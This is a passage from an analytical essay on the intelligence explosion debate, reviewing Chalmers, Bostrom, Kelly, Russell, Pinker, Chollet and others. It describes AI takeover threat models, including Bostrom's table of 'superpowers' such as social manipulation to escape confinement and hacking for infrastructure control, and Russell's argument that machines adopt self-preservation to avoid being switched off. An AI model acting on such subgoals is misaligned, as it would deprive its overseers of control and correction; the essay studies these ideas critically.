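Chalmers then devoted a section of the paper to people who reject the scale. Some, he wrote, think there are many ways to evaluate a mind, none of which deserves the name "intelligence". Others accept general intelligence in humans but doubt that the notion or the correlations behind it apply to machines. A footnote on the debate cites James Flynn, Legg and the statistician Cosma Shalizi, who had argued in 2007 that g is a statistical artefact, so there is a documented link between a critic of g and a restatement of the argument.

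The restated argument needs only some specific capacity, G, that systems can have to different degrees. Systems with more G must be proportionately better at creating systems with still more of it. People must be able to build a system with more G than they have. And another capacity that people care about, H, must increase with G. Intelligence served as both G and H in the original argument. Chalmers suggested programming ability for G and some particular reasoning ability for H.

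In symbols, G(x) is how much of the capacity system x has, and G′(x) is the most that x can give to a system it creates. The explosion in G needs two assumptions:

G′(us) > G(us)

G′(a)/G′(b) ≥ G(a)/G(b), whenever a has more G than b

The first implies that we can build a system with δ times our G, for some δ greater than 1. The second implies that this system is better than us at building such systems by at least the same factor, so it can build one with δ times its own G. After n generations, G is at least δⁿ times our level. If δ is 1.1, a hundredfold increase takes 49 generations.

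These assumptions only have to hold for one type of system that people can build, and for enough generations. Chalmers noted that even a system far below human level overall could in principle start the process if it were good enough at improving itself.

Chalmers required only that H reach any given level, however high, once G is high enough. This is a very weak condition. Suppose a system's persuasiveness rises by one point for every tenfold increase in its programming ability. If δ is 1.1, each point takes about 24 generations. Persuasiveness would eventually pass any given level, but it would climb at a steady rate while programming ability grew exponentially. So when Chalmers wrote that H "will explode" along with G, he claimed more than his condition guarantees. This matters because the case for catastrophe is about H, and people have little to fear from programming ability that never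 leads to anything else.

Chalmers also argued that G could lead to H indirectly, because a system with high G could build others with high H even if it had little H itself. Go makes this more plausible, since the engineers who built the program that beat the world's best players could not have beaten those players themselves. But Go has exact rules and a clear winner, and the program could learn by playing itself millions of times, which is impossible for a skill like fighting real wars.

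The repair therefore turns one question about intelligence into several that evidence could settle. Someone has to show that people can build a system better than themselves at the chosen G, that each gain in G leads to at least as large a gain in the next generation, and that, in machines, potentially harmful abilities rise with G. They also have to show how fast those abilities rise. Chalmers called the strength of such correlations "a substantive open question". The problem of distances also remains, because the formula divides one amount of programming ability by another, which makes sense only if "twice as good a programmer" has a definite meaning.

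### The commentaries of 2012

In 2012 the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* devoted two issues to commentaries on Chalmers's paper. By his count, about seven of the 26 rejected the idea of an intelligence explosion outright, three were mildly sceptical, and about 15 endorsed it or leaned that way.

It is unclear how strongly any of them argued that intelligence is not one thing. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) lists the philosopher Jesse Prinz and the psychiatrist Chris Nunn among commentators who doubted the concept of general intelligence. But in his reply to Prinz, Chalmers answers a different argument: that if an explosion is likely, we are probably already living in a simulation, and its makers will destroy us before we can threaten them. Awret summarises Prinz in much the same way. If Prinz did also attack general intelligence, Chalmers did not respond to that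 point. According to Awret, Nunn held that information depends on context and that this makes intelligence hard to define.

In *Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012), the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen argued that intelligence depends on a rich exchange between the senses, the muscles and the world, so it can't arise in a closed system. He thought superhuman intelligence was possible, but only in a self-organising network of people, computers and other technologies, which he called the "Global Brain".

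Chalmers answered that if bodies and culture are crucial, engineers can build them in. They can put the AI in a robot among other intelligent systems, or simulate its surroundings along with its brain. This answers the claim that a machine could not be intelligent, but it doesn't settle how fast the machine could improve. Engineers can copy a program in seconds, but a robot that learns by handling objects, or a system that learns from chemical experiments, has to wait for each result. If gains in G depend on that kind of learning, the physical world limits their speed. Heylighen's network also complicates the advantage premise, because people would be part of the most capable system as well as its potential victims.

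Dennett complained about human-centred measures of intelligence, and Chalmers replied that such a measure would at least capture something people care about, so an explosion on it would matter enormously. The computer scientist Selmer Bringsjord ranked minds by the class of problems they can compute in principle. Chalmers's argument for an intelligence explosion fails on this scale because, as Bringsjord pointed out, an ordinary computer can't create a system of a higher class. Chalmers answered that mice, apes and Einstein could all belong to one class, so this can't be what people mean when they compare intelligence.

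Chalmers returned to a single scale of intelligence in his reply to Hanson, who had called his conclusion too weak to be interesting because rising IQ scores and cultural development would eventually take humanity just as far. Chalmers calculated that gaining three IQ points a decade would add 90 points in 300 years, enough for AI+ but not for AI++. In the same reply, he restated the proportionality thesis in terms of "intelligence" rather than G, although he had shown two years earlier how to do without a single scale.

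Chalmers thought the whole argument might depend on that thesis, and called it "a mild disappointment" that no commentator had focused on it. This was a little unfair to Aleksander, who had suggested that design capacity might show diminishing returns. Chalmers's reply to him addressed other points.

A teacher in an audience at Berkeley had tested the thesis with a parody about a "superteacher", someone we teach to surpass every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is part of teaching, so a superteacher could produce better teachers still, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Chalmers suspected that proportionality fails here, because a teacher who is 10 per cent better may not turn out pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching. He added that the limits of the human brain may bring diminishing returns. AI design could escape those limits, since a designer can change the machine, but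 that does not mean each improvement in the designer brings an equal improvement in the design.

### Hutter on speed and upper limits

Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, wrote that Chalmers "cleverly circumvents" a definition of intelligence. Hutter had commented on a draft of Chalmers's paper and agreed with nearly all of it, but he thought it left unclear what an explosion of intelligence would be. He distinguished it from an explosion of speed. If a simulated society and everything around it ran a thousand times faster, its members would think the same thoughts and notice no change except that the outside world had slowed down.

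Hutter's own definition, universal intelligence, posed a difficulty because it has a maximum, the score of AIXI, so no agent's score can grow without limit. He used chess to show how much depends on the units. Suppose a perfect player scores 1 and a program's score, I, rises towards 1. If we use 1/(1 − I) instead, a program that improves from 0.99 to 0.999 goes from 100 to 1,000, and its score grows without limit as I approaches 1, although it plays exactly the same games. Hutter doubted that this would be a real explosion. He also pointed out that a tiny lead might decide who survives, much as a split second decides a race. He thought it unlikely that humans are already close to the maximum, but could not rule it out.

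Hutter's doubt later appeared in *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), a survey he co-wrote, which lists the difficulty of measuring intelligence among the counterarguments to an explosion and cites his paper. It also lists a counterargument from the AI researcher Toby Walsh, who remarked that a dog will never beat a decent chess player, however fast it thinks.

### Bostrom's three forms and six abilities

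Nick Bostrom, who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, brought the argument to a wide audience with *Superintelligence* (2014). He kept the general word "superintelligence" but described three forms it could take. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing system in many general fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and thinks vastly better, as people think better than other animals.

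Walsh's dog does not count against the speed form, because that form starts from a human mind. The collective form partly resembles Heylighen's network. Bostrom did not rank the three forms. He considered their indirect reach equal, because each could eventually develop the technology to create the other two. He also allowed that there might be no definite ranking of what they could do directly.

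When Bostrom turned to the advantage premise, he abandoned scores. He wrote that if we somehow learned that a future AI will have an IQ of 6,455, we would have no idea what it could do, and it might be good at little besides IQ tests. He thought a more general measure would have the same problem, so he listed abilities that matter for gaining power and called an extreme degree of any of them a "superpower".

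| Ability | What a system could gain from it |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Improvements to its own mind |
| Strategizing | Distant goals, even against intelligent opponents |
| Social manipulation | Human supporters, and release from confinement |
| Hacking | Computing power, money and control of infrastructure |
| Technology research | Weapons, surveillance and other new technology |
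| Economic productivity | Wealth, which buys influence and equipment |

In Chalmers's terms, intelligence amplification is G and the rest are possible Hs. Bostrom argued that a system capable of intelligence amplification could use it to acquire the other five abilities. He added that a system could also start with a different ability. A brilliant strategist, for example, might get human researchers to concentrate on improving it. So his case requires that a system can convert one ability into others before rivals react, but not that all six rise together from a common source. Such conversion can be slow and detectable, since a superb hacker can steal money and hire programmers with it, but that takes time and leaves traces.

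Bostrom's table is a better reply than a definition to critics who say that intelligence is not what gives power, because they can check row by row whether each ability would bring the stated gain. Yet the same book draws AI progress as one curve of "system capability" against time, which rises past a line for human level and another for the combined ability of civilisation. A single curve can't show a system that becomes superhuman at hacking years before it is any good at strategy. Another drawing ranks minds along one line, with a dull person and a brilliant one almost side by side. Later critics attacked these graphs, and the table does not answer them, because Bostrom's case for a sudden takeoff depends on the curve.

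### Armstrong's case for dangerous specialists

Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom's colleague at the institute, conceded more in a blog post from the same year, *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*. He wrote that researchers had expected general intelligence since 1956, but that narrow systems had handled chess, the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and driving. He thought people in his community should lower their estimate of how feasible general intelligence is. Large language models have since weakened that part of his case. He also held that g shows only that people's abilities correlate, not that people are good at everything, and that a generalist might not be worth the effort of building.

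To show how, he imagined AIs with three kinds of intelligence, each scored from 0 to 100, and multiplied the scores to measure each AI's power. He then supposed that the following three AIs would be equally hard to build.

| | Social | Spatial | Scientific | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Partial specialist | 20 | 20 | 5 | 2,000 |
| Specialist | 100 | 5 | 5 | 2,500 |

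Multiplying the scores favours all-rounders, because a system with almost no ability of one kind ends up with almost no power. Armstrong did this to allow for the argument that a more general opponent would overpower a very narrow one, but the specialist still comes first. Armstrong also assumed that minds of different types combine badly, and gave a social specialist joined to a spatial one scores of only 21, 21 and 5. The pair's power is 2,205, less than either had alone. If engineers could join the two and keep the best of both, the result would score 100, 100 and 5, with a power of 50,000.

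The result depends on his assumption about effort. The specialist's scores add up to 110 and the generalist's to 30, so he in effect assumed that the same effort produces nearly four times as much ability when it is specialised. The model therefore shows only that such an outcome is possible, which is all he claimed. He concluded that the most dangerous AI might have a bare minimum of general intelligence and an overwhelming advantage in one narrow field. One commenter added that a purely narrow tool becomes such a system as soon as a human uses it, because the human supplies the general intelligence.

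Armstrong made this concession about general intelligence but not about risk. If he was right, a machine could be dangerous without a general faculty, so the absence of one is no reason for comfort. He remained convinced that general intelligence is possible and deserves the most worry.

### Thorstad's objection to the growth premise

Thorstad accepted for the sake of argument what Prinz and others had doubted, that general intelligence is a coherent concept and that machines might approach the human level of it. He also noted that Chalmers's argument might not need the concept. He objected that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom had given good reason to expect intelligence to keep growing at an accelerating rate until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

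Chalmers's main evidence for proportionality was a comparison between Alan Turing and an average person. He wrote that the difference in their design capacity is fairly small, yet Turing's work led to a computer and the average person's led to nothing important. Thorstad replied that this is a single data point from the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. He added that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing without being able to design a computer. Replacing "intelligence" with G does not fix the example, because G has to pass from the designer to the thing designed, and it is not obvious that Turing's machines could design anything.

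Bostrom had written the growth rate of intelligence as design effort divided by "recalcitrance", the effort each further gain takes. (He called design effort "optimization power", but did not mean Yudkowsky's measure.) In his fastest model, people keep working on the system, the system adds effort in proportion to its own intelligence, and recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises. In that model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level within 18 months, and then goes to infinity.

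Nearly all of this comes from the assumption about recalcitrance. With the same starting speed but constant recalcitrance, the thousandfold gain would take more than 13 years. If recalcitrance rose in proportion to intelligence, the gain would take more than 2,000 years.

To argue for falling recalcitrance, Bostrom supposed that systems had been doubling in capacity every 18 months under roughly constant effort, in line with the historical growth of computing power. Thorstad cited economists who found that the research effort needed to sustain that growth increased eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. He also denied that intelligence doubles when hardware does. The best chips had about 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, and he doubted that anyone would say computers had become 33 million times more intelligent.

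Thorstad backed this up with evidence that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, weather forecasting and other tasks. For the two games, however, the result depends on the units. In the Elo rating system, every extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds by ten, so a steady rise in rating means exponential growth in those odds. The problem with distances that Chalmers and Hutter had noticed therefore affects Thorstad's evidence too. His strongest point, which doesn't depend on that evidence, is that if nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest stays the same, the whole process becomes only ten times faster.

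The growth premise can still hold if each advance takes more research than the last, because in an intelligence explosion the AI systems supply the extra research. The outcome depends on whether the supply of research grows faster than the amount needed. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, cites Chalmers and compares the two using a ratio from economics, r = λ/β, where λ measures how much more progress comes from more research and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find. Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers. If their efficiency doubles, the amount of research doubles, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, while the increased difficulty of finding new ideas divides it by 2^β. Growth accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026)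 derives a condition of the same form.

Thorstad's worry about bottlenecks reappears in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). If research needs both thinking and computing power, and neither can easily replace the other, adding more AI researchers to the same computers helps less and less, and the process gradually stops. Economists can try to estimate how easily one replaces the other.

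Philosophers have also defended the singularity hypothesis against recent critics. *rebooting the singularity* offers two strategies, in a philosophical half and an empirical half, and urges people to take the idea more seriously. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* concedes that the most extreme takeoffs are highly improbable, but holds that self-improvement could still quickly change what AI systems can do in ways that matter for safety. This weaker claim does not require growth across orders of magnitude, since a modest burst of progress would be enough if it improved one of the abilities in Bostrom's table so much that people could no longer respond.

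## 2014–2019: Kelly, Pinker and Chollet against a single scale, and the replies

In 2017 Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of the technology magazine *Wired*, attacked Bostrom's drawings, which show intelligence as one rising line, in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*. He thought most technical people picture intelligence this way, like loudness in decibels, with small animals at the quiet end, geniuses near the loud end and a superintelligence off the chart.

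### Kelly's five claims

Kelly offered five "heresies" to dispute the assumptions he saw behind the fear of an AI takeover. He argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept; that human minds are not general-purpose, and AIs won't be either; that cost will limit attempts to reproduce human thinking in other materials; that no dimension of intelligence is infinite; and that intelligence is only one factor in progress.

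His evidence for the first claim came mostly from animals. He argued that if intelligence were a single dimension, we could rank animals as different as an octopus, a parrot, a horse and a blue whale, and that nobody has evidence of such a ranking. A squirrel can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, far more than any person could. Kelly also pointed out that every living species is equally evolved, so evolution doesn't place people above other species.

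Kelly's point about evolution is true, but it doesn't support his argument. Cheetahs and tortoises have been evolving for equally long, and cheetahs are still faster. The squirrel is better evidence, because a squirrel and a person each do something better than the other, like minds A and C in the table of imaginary minds. But even when some pairs of minds can't be ranked, other pairs can be, like A and B.

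Kelly's own essay relies on such comparisons. He wrote that machines already exceed people in certain dimensions and will exceed us in many more, but that "no one entity will do all we do better". That prediction could be true or false only if doing "all we do better" means something. So his position was that no machine will be smarter than people in this sense, not that the idea is meaningless. His list of possible minds also includes one that can create a greater mind, which can create a yet greater one, and so on, as in Good's intelligence explosion but with "greater" in place of "more intelligent".

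The prediction depends on his second claim. He argued that engineers can't optimise every dimension at once, so a mind that does everything will do each thing worse than a specialist. He compared AI with the machines of the past 200 years, which as a class outrun and outlift people, although no single machine beats an average person at everything. The comparison isn't very reassuring, because people could lose control to a collection of machines as easily as to one.

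Kelly's last claim is the most damaging to the growth and advantage premises. He called the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress "thinkism". Against it, he argued that living cells take days, months or years to respond to an experiment, and that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. He expected attempts to invent better minds to face the same limits, because they need data and trial and error as well as thought. This is a good argument, but it doesn't depend on how many dimensions intelligence has, so someone who believed that a single scale could measure intelligence perfectly could accept all of it.

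Kelly was also less dismissive of the risk than his title suggests. He put the chance of a superhuman AI above zero and agreed that engineers should work out how to give AIs values that match ours. But he thought such an unlikely event shouldn't guide policy, just as the chance of an asteroid strike shouldn't guide city planning.

### Felten's baseball players and Russell's chimpanzees

Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, replied on a university blog in *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*. He observed that all five heresies could be true and superintelligence could still exist, because it only has to outperform us. His example was playing centre field in baseball, which takes many separate skills, including running, throwing and hitting. Every major-league centre fielder is vastly better at the job than Felten because they beat him at all of them.

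A reader objected by asking whether we know the component skills of intelligence nearly as well as those of a centre fielder. We don't. Felten can show that "more intelligent" can have a meaning without listing all those skills, but he would need the full list to show that machines will become more intelligent than people.

Felten also changed the comparison premise. He wrote that if machine intelligence stays multi-dimensional, machines will pass us in one dimension after another rather than at a single moment, and that they had already been doing so for years. His argument replaces the "human level" line on Bostrom's graph with a growing list of abilities in which machines surpass us, but it doesn't establish how long that list must be before people are in danger.

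The computer scientist Stuart Russell took up that question in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019). He agreed with much of the objection, writing that people can't be lined up in strict order of intelligence and that comparing the intelligence of the Go program AlphaGo and Google's search engine is "quite meaningless". He then gave Felten's answer, that a machine could exceed people in all relevant dimensions, but called this a rather strong assumption that he did not need.

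His main reply compared people with chimpanzees, which probably have better short-term memory, even for sequences of digits. Short-term memory is an important dimension of intelligence, so by Kelly's reasoning people are not smarter than chimpanzees. But chimpanzees survive only because people allow it. The lack of a ranking does not protect them, and it would not protect us from machines.

The evidence about memory is weaker than Russell's example suggests. In the best-known experiment, at Kyoto University, five numerals flashed on a touchscreen before white squares covered them, and the subject had to touch the squares in numerical order. Nine students did worse as the flash got shorter, and a young chimpanzee called Ayumu beat them. But Ayumu had practised the task, unlike the students. In *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, Silberberg and Kearns (2009) let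 two people practise, and both matched Ayumu's accuracy. Two people are a small sample, but enough to show that the untrained students had not reached the human limit.

Ayumu may still have some advantage. Live Science's *Chimps Have Better Short-term Memory Than Humans* describes a video in which he recalls the positions and order of the numerals from 1 to 9. In another test, chimpanzees had to avoid boxes they had already searched. The best of them kept track of at least four items, and one kept track of more than seven. The Conversation's *Chimpanzees’ working memory is remarkably similar to our own* presents that result as a similarity between chimpanzees and humans. The numeral task also doesn't measure memory alone. In *Sequence Order in the Range 1 to 19 by Chimpanzees*, accuracy fell as the number of numerals rose, even when the numerals stayed visible.

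If people equal chimpanzees at short-term memory, the chimpanzee example no longer shows a weaker mix of abilities beating a stronger one on some dimension, and becomes another case like Felten's. Russell's argument still holds because Kelly gave a better example in squirrels, which remember where acorns are better than we do but have no say in whether we cut down the wood.

The argument shows that one mix of abilities can dominate another in practice even if neither is better at everything. A defender can therefore stop ranking intelligence on a single scale and still argue that AI is dangerous. But the argument doesn't identify which abilities made the difference, or give any reason to expect AI to have them. People were also physically much the same as today for most of the time that they posed no threat to chimpanzees' survival. Whatever gave us power over chimpanzees took a long time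 to accumulate, and much of it lies in tools, language and large societies rather than in any one brain.

Russell quoted Kelly by name in his reply and showed that the argument for AI risk did not need the claim that machines will be smarter than people. But he did not rebuild his case around Kelly's objection, and he kept writing about "superintelligent" machines.

### Whether trade-offs in brains apply to machines

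Neither reply refuted Kelly's engineering maxim. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel had developed it into a general principle that improving one mental skill impairs others, so that specialists will always beat generalists. The blogger Kaura answered both men in *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*.

Kaura accepted that no mind can be best at everything but denied that human brains are close to the limit. Brains have to save energy, get rid of heat and fit through the birth canal. Smaller and more tightly packed neurons seem to help with complex information, but ours are already near the size at which random misfires would disrupt them. Evolution also shaped the brain for reproduction and life in groups, and much of what the brain does well has little to do with science or engineering. A machine could give up those abilities. It might also switch between ways of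 thinking as a task required, which would make many of its trade-offs temporary.

One of the weaker replies is Kaura's argument that the trade-offs Hoel described can't be very important because people's mental abilities correlate positively. Differences in health or upbringing could make those abilities correlate even if every brain faced trade-offs. Similarly, the good qualities of cars correlate, but designers still have to choose between speed and fuel economy.

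The better argument is about resources. Suppose each unit of resources gives a mind one point of skill. A mind with 10 units can have 2 points in each of five skills, or 10 points in one. A mind with 100 units can have 20 points in each of the five, which beats the first mind at everything, including its speciality. It would still lose to a specialist with 100 units at that specialist's skill. Kelly's maxim shows only that a general AI would be worse than specialised AIs with the same resources, which doesn't settle whether it would be worse than people.

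Hoel thought specialised AIs would compete with a general one. Kaura doubted that they would protect us, because we might not understand the general AI's plans well enough to know which specialised AIs we needed. Kaura was assuming that the general AI would already be ahead of the people using the specialised ones. A commenter on the post pointed out that specialisation could prevent that. If a mind is made of many parts, engineers will improve it part by part, and progress will be gradual and spread across many systems. That would weaken the growth premise even if machines eventually surpassed us at everything.

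Kaura changed the comparison premise by using "cognition" to mean skill at predicting and influencing the real world more powerfully than humanity as a whole can. This excludes abilities irrelevant to control, such as memory for acorns, and raises the standard from one person to everyone together. Kaura admitted that we don't know very well which skills the definition should include.

### Pinker on intelligence and the wish to dominate

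The psychologist Steven Pinker had been making a different complaint since at least 2015. In an answer from that year, which Scientific American quotes, he said that stories of AI takeover project "a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He made the full case in his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018), and Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots* is adapted from it.

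Pinker defined intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal. He argued that the goal comes from somewhere else, so being smart is different from wanting something. In his view, people combine intelligence with a desire to beat rivals and gather resources because they evolved by natural selection, which is competitive. A machine designed by engineers need not have that desire. It could be like the shmoos, cartoon creatures who use their ingenuity to barbecue themselves for human diners. He compared the worry that clever machines will try to rule us to a worry that jets, because they fly better than eagles, will start to carry off our cattle.

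This is an objection to an unstated premise of Good's argument. Even if machines become far more capable than people and could therefore take power, they would also need a reason to take it.

Bostrom agreed with Pinker that intelligence and goals are separate. His orthogonality thesis is that nearly any level of intelligence can be combined with nearly any final goal. Pinker concluded that we have no reason to expect intelligent machines to seek conquest, and Bostrom that we have no reason to expect them to be kind. Both conclusions follow, so they disagree about what goals machines will have and what those goals will lead them to do.

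Russell replied that nobody has to give a machine a desire for power or survival. He argued that a machine pursuing almost any objective will adopt these as subgoals, because it can't achieve the objective if someone switches it off. His reply also applies to Yann LeCun, then Facebook's director of AI research, who had said that AIs would have no instinct for self-preservation unless people built one in. LeCun later denied that general intelligence exists at all.

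The reply works for a machine that can represent its own off switch and plan around it. AlphaGo had an objective, and losing power would have stopped it from winning, but it could not represent anything beyond the board. So the subgoals appear only in systems with a fairly broad model of their own situation, and the question about motives is partly a question about abilities. Russell was defending a premise here rather than changing one. Kaura's post already lists the point among the basic ideas readers should know.

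Pinker's other objection is closer to Kelly's. He called it a fallacy to see intelligence as a boundless continuum of power that can solve any problem. He saw it instead as a "contraption of gadgets", software modules that each contain knowledge of how to pursue certain goals in certain domains. He found the concept of artificial general intelligence "barely coherent" and described each AI system of the time as an idiot savant. That description no longer fits well, since a single language model can now write programs, translate and solve mathematical problems. Such a model could still be made up of gadgets, because a system can have broad abilities without one faculty behind them. In his article, Russell answers Pinker on motives and safety but does not discuss the gadgets.

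In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, Pinker added that an AI that tried to seize power would remain "an impotent brain in a vat" without human cooperation. One answer, from Kaura's post, is that people will connect AI systems to the world themselves because they want the systems to be useful, and will keep doing so as long as the systems seem to share their values.

Pinker also rejected the fear that a machine told to make paper clips might turn everything into them. He thought it absurd that a machine could be brilliant enough to rearrange matter and still misunderstand its instructions, because interpreting what people mean and balancing conflicting goals are part of intelligence. This is hard to reconcile with his first objection. If goals are separate from intelligence, a machine can understand what people meant and have no reason to act on it. Russell made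 much the same point to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who had argued that a program clever enough to subvert society would understand the problems it was causing. Russell wrote that the machine may well be aware of those problems but that they are not its concern.

Pinker's remaining reason for expecting AI to be safe was engineering practice. He quoted Russell's own remark that civil engineers don't talk about "building bridges that don't fall down", because they just call it building bridges. But Russell replied that a culture of safety consists of people who point out how things could fail and find ways to prevent it.

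### The no free lunch theorem

François Chollet, an AI researcher at Google and the creator of the programming library Keras, disputed the growth premise. In *The Singularity is not coming*, an essay from 2012, he wrote that an intelligence explosion made no sense to him because of the definition of intelligence, but he did not make that argument until 2017, in *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. Yudkowsky answered it passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), which MIRI published.

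Chollet wrote that there is no such thing as general intelligence. As proof, he cited the "no free lunch" theorem, by which no method beats any other across all possible problems. Legg and Hutter had already had to answer the same theorem.

To see why, suppose someone tosses a coin three times and we guess the third result after seeing the first two. Any first two results leave two possible sequences, one ending in heads and the other in tails, so every rule for guessing is right in exactly four of the eight possible sequences. If all eight are equally likely, guessing that the third toss will match the second is no better than guessing that it won't.

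Now suppose the coin may be biased and every degree of bias is equally likely. Three heads then has a probability of 1/4, as does three tails, and each of the six mixed sequences has a probability of 1/12. Guessing a match succeeds for both unmixed sequences and two of the mixed ones, with a total probability of 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/12 + 1/12 = 2/3.

| Guess for the third toss | All sequences equally likely | Coin with unknown bias |
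|---|---|---|
| Same as the second | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Different from the second | 1/2 | 1/3 |

The theorem applies to the middle column. Our world is more like the right-hand one, where past experience helps predict the future and some methods are better than others.

Yudkowsky used coins to argue that some methods are also more general than others. A rule that always gives heads a 73 per cent chance does well with only one kind of coin. Laplace's rule of succession gives heads a chance of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) after M heads and N tails. It starts at 50 per cent, reaches about 67 per cent after 150 heads and 75 tails, and can learn any bias. A person is more general still, because they can notice a repeating pattern such as heads, tails, tails. Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that no real computer could carry out, is the most general of these and learns any pattern that a short program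 can produce.

Yudkowsky was right that the theorem doesn't rule out general intelligence, but his order of methods, which he called informal, is not a complete scale. It uses performance in a world with regularities like ours to rank methods that are far apart. Ranking two methods that are good at different regularities would still require weights, as ranking Legg and Hutter's agents did.

### Intelligence in its setting

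Chollet's second argument was that a mind works only as part of a larger system that includes a body, an environment and a culture. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days. Children who grow up without human company do not develop human intelligence. He concluded that nobody can increase intelligence without limit just by improving the brain, any more than a factory can raise its output just by speeding up the conveyor belt.

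Yudkowsky accepted that minds need experience but saw no reason why they should need much of it. He suggested that an AI might learn to use an octopus's body in three days, and noted that humans, unlike octopuses, can walk on the Moon, though none of our ancestors ever did. He gave an evolutionary explanation for the children raised without human contact. Human babies have always grown up among people, so there was no selection pressure to build in what that company reliably provides. He argued that this doesn't prove an engineer couldn't build it in.

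His favourite counterexample was AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself Go from scratch in three days and surpassed everything people had learned about the game. He saw no strong reason why a more general system couldn't do the same with scientific reasoning. But Go is an unusually easy case because every game has a clear winner. Mathematical proofs can be checked in a similar way, while new drugs and political strategies can't. The example refutes the claim that no machine can surpass knowledge built up over centuries of human culture, but it doesn't show how many fields are like Go.

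Chollet also pointed out that people with very high IQs don't take over the world. Yudkowsky replied that all human brains have nearly the same design, so we can learn little from the differences between them about what a very different machine could do. He asked why the same reasoning would not prove that people can't build rockets, since the smartest chimpanzees don't build them.

### Civilisation as the improver

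Chollet credited progress to civilisation because he thought one brain could do little alone. He wrote that billions of people with books, computers and institutions will eventually create superhuman AI, but that this AI will be no more able than a single person to create a greater one by itself. He expected it to contribute to a centuries-old process of improvement, which he said has produced only linear progress because bottlenecks always appear.

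Yudkowsky replied that a single system can sometimes outdo civilisation, as chess and Go programs had. He also cited Garry Kasparov, who won a game against thousands of people coordinating online. Yudkowsky concluded that human brains combine badly because speech is slow. A machine with larger and faster parts might therefore need far less than a thousand times one brain's power to beat a thousand people. The Kasparov game is good evidence that crowds are inefficient, but not that one mind can do without civilisation, since Kasparov had learned from generations of other players.

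Both men overstated their case on growth. Chollet claimed that no complex system in the real world grows by a constant factor in each period, and Yudkowsky answered that world economic output refutes this. It does, but an economy that grows by 3 per cent a year takes about 23 years to double, which nobody would call an explosion. The speed of self-improvement matters more than whether the growth is exponential. Yudkowsky guessed that if AI researchers' brains ran a thousand times faster, progress might be only 50 times faster, because the researchers would still have to wait for their computers. So he accepted that there are bottlenecks, but disagreed with Chollet about how much they would slow progress.

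Yudkowsky mostly defended the growth premise, though he no longer worded it as he had in 1998, when he coined "seed AI" for a system that starts improving itself. He now preferred to ask about "capability gain", meaning how a system's power increases with more resources and further improvement. This wording continued his 2013 work on returns and was not a concession to Chollet. He was more flexible about the comparison premise. He wrote that people have nuclear weapons and octopuses don't, and that anyone who objects to describing this as a gap in intelligence can "call it what you like".

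### Chollet's measure of learning

Two years later, in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet described the theorem differently, explaining that it assumes a uniform distribution of problems, which the tasks that matter in our universe don't fit. Yudkowsky had corrected him on this point. It's unclear whether Yudkowsky's reply prompted the change, since he isn't among the four colleagues Chollet thanks for comments on the draft.

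He replaced the theorem with an analogy to physical fitness. People who run well also tend to do well at other sports, so tests of fitness would yield a general factor much like g. But the human body isn't general in any absolute sense, since it would not survive long on Venus. Human minds are limited in the same way. People are good at finding a short route between points on a map, but they do worse than a very simple rule at finding the longest one. He concluded that general intelligence is a matter of degree and always relative to some range of tasks.

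Chollet wanted to separate intelligence from skill. A developer can "buy" skill at almost any task by building in knowledge or by supplying endless training data, and the result may be useless at anything else. He therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Leaving out some details, his formula is:

Intelligence = average over tasks of [value × skill × expected (difficulty ÷ (priors + experience))]

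"Skill" is a level of performance that counts as solving the task, and "value" is how much we care about solving it. "Priors" measure how much of the solution the system had from the start, and "experience" measures how much relevant new information it received while learning. "Difficulty" is the part of the solution not supplied by the system's starting knowledge or by the simplest answer to the training examples. Chollet defined priors, experience and difficulty using the lengths of programs, as Legg and Hutter had done for environments.

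Suppose two systems learn the same task to the same level. The difficulty is 0.6 for each and both have priors of 0.1, but the first needs experience of 0.2 and the second needs 0.5. Dividing difficulty by the sum of priors and experience gives 0.6 ÷ 0.3 = 2 for the first and 0.6 ÷ 0.6 = 1 for the second, so the first is twice as intelligent on this task, although the two are equally skilled.

Chollet created the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of 1,000 puzzles made of coloured grids, to test for this ability. Each puzzle gives about three examples of one grid turning into another, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. He kept 200 puzzles private so that developers could not prepare for them.

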